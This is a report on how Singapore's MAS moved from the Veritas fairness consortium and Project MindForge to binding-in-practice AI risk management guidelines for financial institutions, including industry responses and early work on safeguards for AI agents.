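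In its invitation, *Veritas, AI Verify, And Beyond*, the AI Verify Foundation recommended the combined toolkit to firms that had not built their own testing tools or wanted to supplement them. These firms have more to gain from free software than the large banks that tested version 2.0. The foundation also said that the community had asked for the integration, and the invitation's page records that 83 people attended. Neither the request nor the attendance shows that a firm has tested a model with the plugin, and the foundation's accounts do not name one that has. The best public evidence of use still concerns the original software and comes from two of its testers. OCBC connected it to its model-building tools in 2022, and DBS drew on it for its fairness controls in 2023.

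## What happened to the consortium and how MAS supervises AI now

MAS published the last numbered phase of Veritas in June 2023, and its release that month described future work. MAS does not appear to have announced that the consortium was dissolving, though people often give 2023 as the year it ended. Rahmat Lim & Partners reported that the consortium would spend the coming years on training in responsible AI and helping more institutions adopt the methodologies and the toolkit. The consortium also planned to build a community of open-source developers with the help of AI suppliers.

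### Dissolved or dormant?

The main evidence that the consortium ended in 2023 is the lack of later work. No fourth phase or further Veritas white paper seems to have followed, and the last listed release of the original toolkit predates the June announcement. Later writers also treat Veritas as past work, though people write this way about any finished publication, whether or not the group behind it still meets. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* lists it with the FEAT principles among the ethical frameworks MAS had already issued. In a January 2026 letter to MAS, the trade body Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) used the past tense for approaches that the initiative had "explored".

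There are also signs that Veritas continued after 2023. The AI Verify plugin, released in 2025, lists MAS Veritas as one of its developers, and MAS took part in the launch. ASIFMA's letter links to a Veritas page among the schemes and initiatives on MAS's website. This is reasonable evidence that MAS kept the name and some of the software in use, but poor evidence that the 31 firms were still working together.

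"Dormant" therefore fits the consortium better than "dissolved". The most likely explanation is that MAS and the larger members moved on to generative AI and had no reason to formally close the consortium. MAS has since given its new AI work other names. In 2026 it set up a Future of Finance Institute to speed up the adoption of new financial technology. AI is the institute's first subject, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

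### Project MindForge

The most direct successor is Project MindForge, which MAS announced in June 2023, the same month as the Phase Three results. MAS described it as driven by the Veritas Initiative.

Generative AI needed separate work because the Veritas fairness tests compare predictions with true outcomes. A bank can calculate a false negative rate for a credit model because it eventually learns who repaid. But when a chatbot summarises a customer's complaint, the bank has no single correct summary to check it against. The chatbot may also invent a fact or reveal another customer's data, and fairness metrics would not detect either problem.

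MindForge's first phase ended in November 2023 with a risk framework for generative AI that covers seven areas. Four correspond to the FEAT principles: fairness and bias, ethics and impact, accountability and governance, and transparency and explainability. The other three are monitoring and stability, legal and regulatory risk, and cyber and data security.

In its second phase, the project expanded to cover all AI in finance and produced two handbooks. The first, for executives, came out while MAS's guidelines were still a proposal. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* says the consortium intended the handbook to help institutions with very different amounts of AI experience implement those guidelines.

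The second handbook is more practical and forms the main part of an "AI Risk Management Toolkit", which MAS published on 20 March 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia places this toolkit in phase two of MindForge and notes that its case studies come from participating institutions. The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Despite the similar name, the Veritas Toolkit serves a different purpose. A bank that wants to compare how a model treats men and women still needs software such as the Veritas package to calculate error rates, which a handbook cannot do.

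### From observations to guidelines

While MindForge was writing advice with the industry, MAS was also working on supervision. On 5 December 2024, it published a paper on how institutions manage the risk of AI models. The paper described good practice in governance, risk identification, and processes throughout an AI system's life, but created no new duties. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the law firm K&L Gates, calls the contents recommendations, while Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*, a database entry, calls them observations.

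On 13 November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on those three subjects and a fourth, staff skills and technology. Sanganeria's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* links the proposal to the spread of generative AI and agents through business processes, customer dealings and employees' work. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October.

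The guidelines take effect in two steps. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the date for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for life cycle controls and capabilities. The draft placed fairness among the life cycle controls. If the final guidelines do the same, MAS will not expect institutions to meet its fairness controls until almost ten years after it issued the FEAT principles.

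An institution that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the institution's risk. This gives banks a much stronger reason to comply than they had with Veritas. The final guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but likely to require major compliance work.

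### What MAS expects of institutions

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* gives the fullest public account of the guidelines' contents, but it covers the November 2025 draft. The final guidelines keep the draft's four main parts in the same order, though details within them may have changed.

Under MAS's draft, the controls an institution needs depend on how much it relies on AI. Every institution needs at least a basic policy on AI use. One that has built AI into its business processes also needs a framework for overseeing it, a way to find out where staff use it, an AI inventory, and a method for ranking its risks. Institutions can fit the remaining controls to the risk of each use. The draft does not count a calculator that only follows fixed rules as AI.

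**Oversight.** The board and senior management are responsible for AI risk across the whole institution. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that, in the final version, this includes setting the risk appetite, or how much AI risk the institution will accept. In the draft, MAS also proposed that an institution whose overall AI risk is material should set up a dedicated committee drawn from several departments.

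Institutions keep an accurate, up-to-date **inventory** of their AI use cases, systems or models. In the draft, a model turns data into an output such as an estimate, a system contains one or more models, and a use case is the real situation in which someone applies them. One model can therefore have several use cases with very different risks.

The institution rates each item's risk materiality on at least three dimensions: impact, complexity, and how much the institution relies on it. It does this twice, once as if there were no controls and once with the controls in place.

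Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model and uses the score alone to decide who gets a loan. Impact and reliance are both high, so the first rating is high. The bank then has a loan officer review every refusal, which reduces its reliance on the score and may lower the second rating. If the bank used the same model only to decide which customers to call first, both ratings would probably be lower. The second rating is easy to set too low, because a loan officer who agrees with nearly every score hardly reduces the risk.

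The draft lists 12 areas for life cycle controls, from data management through testing and independent review to monitoring, changes and retirement. One area is fairness, where institutions define what counts as a fair outcome, then set up controls to find and reduce harmful bias.

**Third-party AI.** An institution checks AI from outside suppliers as thoroughly as the risk of using it requires. The draft suggests that the institution do extra testing if a supplier discloses too little about its product. The final guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

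### Veritas and the guidelines compared

The table sets the Veritas methods beside the draft guidelines, as Baker McKenzie and ASIFMA describe them.

| Matter | Veritas methods | Draft guidelines of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that an institution chooses to assess | All AI at all financial institutions |
| Board | Knows which systems are in use | Oversees AI risk across the institution |
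| Inventory | Implied by sorting models into risk categories | Explicit, with regular reviews |
| Risk ranking | Complexity, autonomy, possible damage, number of people affected | Impact, complexity, reliance |
| Fairness | Institution sets an objective and metric, and answers 17 questions | Institution defines fair outcomes and controls harmful bias |
| Personal attributes | Written justification before deployment | "Protected attributes", which ASIFMA wanted MAS to define more clearly |
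| Ethics | Check against the institution's own code of conduct | No control of that name |
| Transparency | Whether to explain, to whom and in how much detail | Extent depends on risk |
| Outside suppliers | Someone answers for their models | Checks on onboarding, development and deployment |
| Cybersecurity and retirement | Outside the FEAT principles | Separate controls |

Most importantly, MAS still lets each institution define fairness for itself. It also kept the principle that effort should match risk, which the seven pilot institutions stressed in 2023.

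The guidelines are much broader than Veritas, which begins once a team has picked a system to assess and so offers little protection against a system that nobody thought to pick. An inventory addresses this problem directly. The guidelines also cover failures unrelated to unequal treatment, such as a cyberattack or a supplier's unannounced update. Security has since become more pressing, and Tan reports that in July 2026 MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce on cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models.

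MAS left the step-by-step fairness procedure out of its draft guidelines, so a bank could define fair outcomes so loosely that its system would pass any test. A supervisor might object, but would have less to check the bank against than a Veritas assessor, who has the team's written objective and metric. A bank can avoid this problem by using the Veritas assessment as its fairness control, which is compatible with the guidelines.

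It is harder to say how much of this similarity comes from Veritas. The link to the FEAT principles is well documented, at least for the draft guidelines. Baker McKenzie says MAS intended the guidelines to complement the principles, and Stephenson Harwood's *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025) says they build on them. The documented link to Veritas is indirect. Veritas gave rise to MindForge, which wrote a handbook to support the guidelines.

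The other similarities are weak evidence of Veritas's influence. Banks ranked, reviewed and monitored their financial models before Veritas existed, so MAS could have taken those steps from ordinary model risk management. Even the freedom to define fairness has support elsewhere, including from the French banking and insurance supervisor.

### What the industry objected to

ASIFMA supported the proposal overall but disputed many of its details. Its main complaint about workload was the inventory. It argued that requiring a full entry for every use case, model, system and supplier's AI feature would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It also asked whether several agents running on one system would each need an entry. It wanted the inventory to focus on uses that could meaningfully affect customers or operations, with full entries for higher-risk uses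 and minimal ones for the rest.

Minimal entries for low-risk uses are sensible. An institution has to know about a use before it can judge the risk, so an inventory that left these uses out altogether would defeat its purpose, and a short entry takes little work.

Most ASIFMA members also opposed treating complexity as a main measure of risk. They argued that a simple model can be dangerous if it affects clients, while a complicated internal tool may be harmless. They objected in particular to the draft classing all AI agents as complex, because a label that applies to every agent cannot help an institution tell them apart. The members' argument is good with respect to the size of the harm, but complexity also affects how soon anyone notices an error. ASIFMA's compromise, to let complexity adjust a rating without determining it, addresses both points.

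ASIFMA also considered a new committee unnecessary, because most institutions already have risk committees that could do the work. It wanted global firms to be able to rely on committees and inventories outside Singapore, which fits the pilots' lesson about a consistent framework across countries. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), a short report on the final version, does not mention committees, inventories or complexity, but it says that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profile.

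MAS's response is clearer on the timetable and on supporting materials. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition period, which ASIFMA accepted on condition that MAS supplied checklists, toolkits and templates. ASIFMA also suggested a longer or phased timetable for the more complex areas. The final guidelines give institutions 24 months for the life cycle controls and capabilities, and the MindForge toolkit came out seven weeks after ASIFMA's letter. Other respondents may have asked for the same things, so these outcomes can't be attributed to ASIFMA alone.

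MAS conceded less on third-party AI. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover AI that an institution buys, but not AI that a supplier merely uses while providing some other service. It argued that institutions cannot inspect systems that run entirely inside another company. It also proposed making whoever is best placed to manage each risk responsible for it, and cited Veritas as a precedent. Inspecting such systems is difficult in practice, but customers have no contract with their bank's suppliers and can complain only to the bank. MAS kept institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, which gave them a reason to demand better information from suppliers.

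ASIFMA objected to references to particular kinds of computer chip because they could soon be out of date. It also doubted that every system could have a "kill switch" for immediate shutdown, or that developers could reproduce a model's exact results. It wanted more detail on fairness, and asked MAS to define protected attributes for Singapore, advise on proxy variables (those that stand in for a protected attribute, as a postcode can for ethnicity), and give more concrete direction on what to test and monitor.

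Veritas had spent three years on those questions, yet ASIFMA did not cite it in this part of the letter. That suggests the Veritas fairness assessment had not become standard practice among ASIFMA's members. The evidence is modest, because many members are asset managers, law firms and other businesses that make few decisions about individual borrowers. The request also shows a limit of the methodology. Veritas can help a bank justify its use of a personal attribute, but only the regulator, MAS, can say which attributes it cares about.

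### AI agents

ASIFMA also criticised the draft for relying on assumptions from traditional machine learning, even though the draft mentioned agents. ASIFMA asked for guidance on systems in which several agents work together and one agent's mistake can grow as others act on it. The final guidelines cover agents, and Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

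MAS has already started on some of this. In July 2026, it was working with financial firms to develop safeguards for AI agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). The work is part of BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme that supports the responsible development and deployment of AI in finance.

In November MAS announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. Many institutions had yet to set terms or channels for agents to use financial services, MAS's Chia Der Jiun said, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). If a customer's agent asks a bank to move $5,000, for example, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether the customer allowed it to make payments, and up to what amount. A Veritas assessment would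 not answer these questions because it examines the institution's own systems, not the customer's agent.
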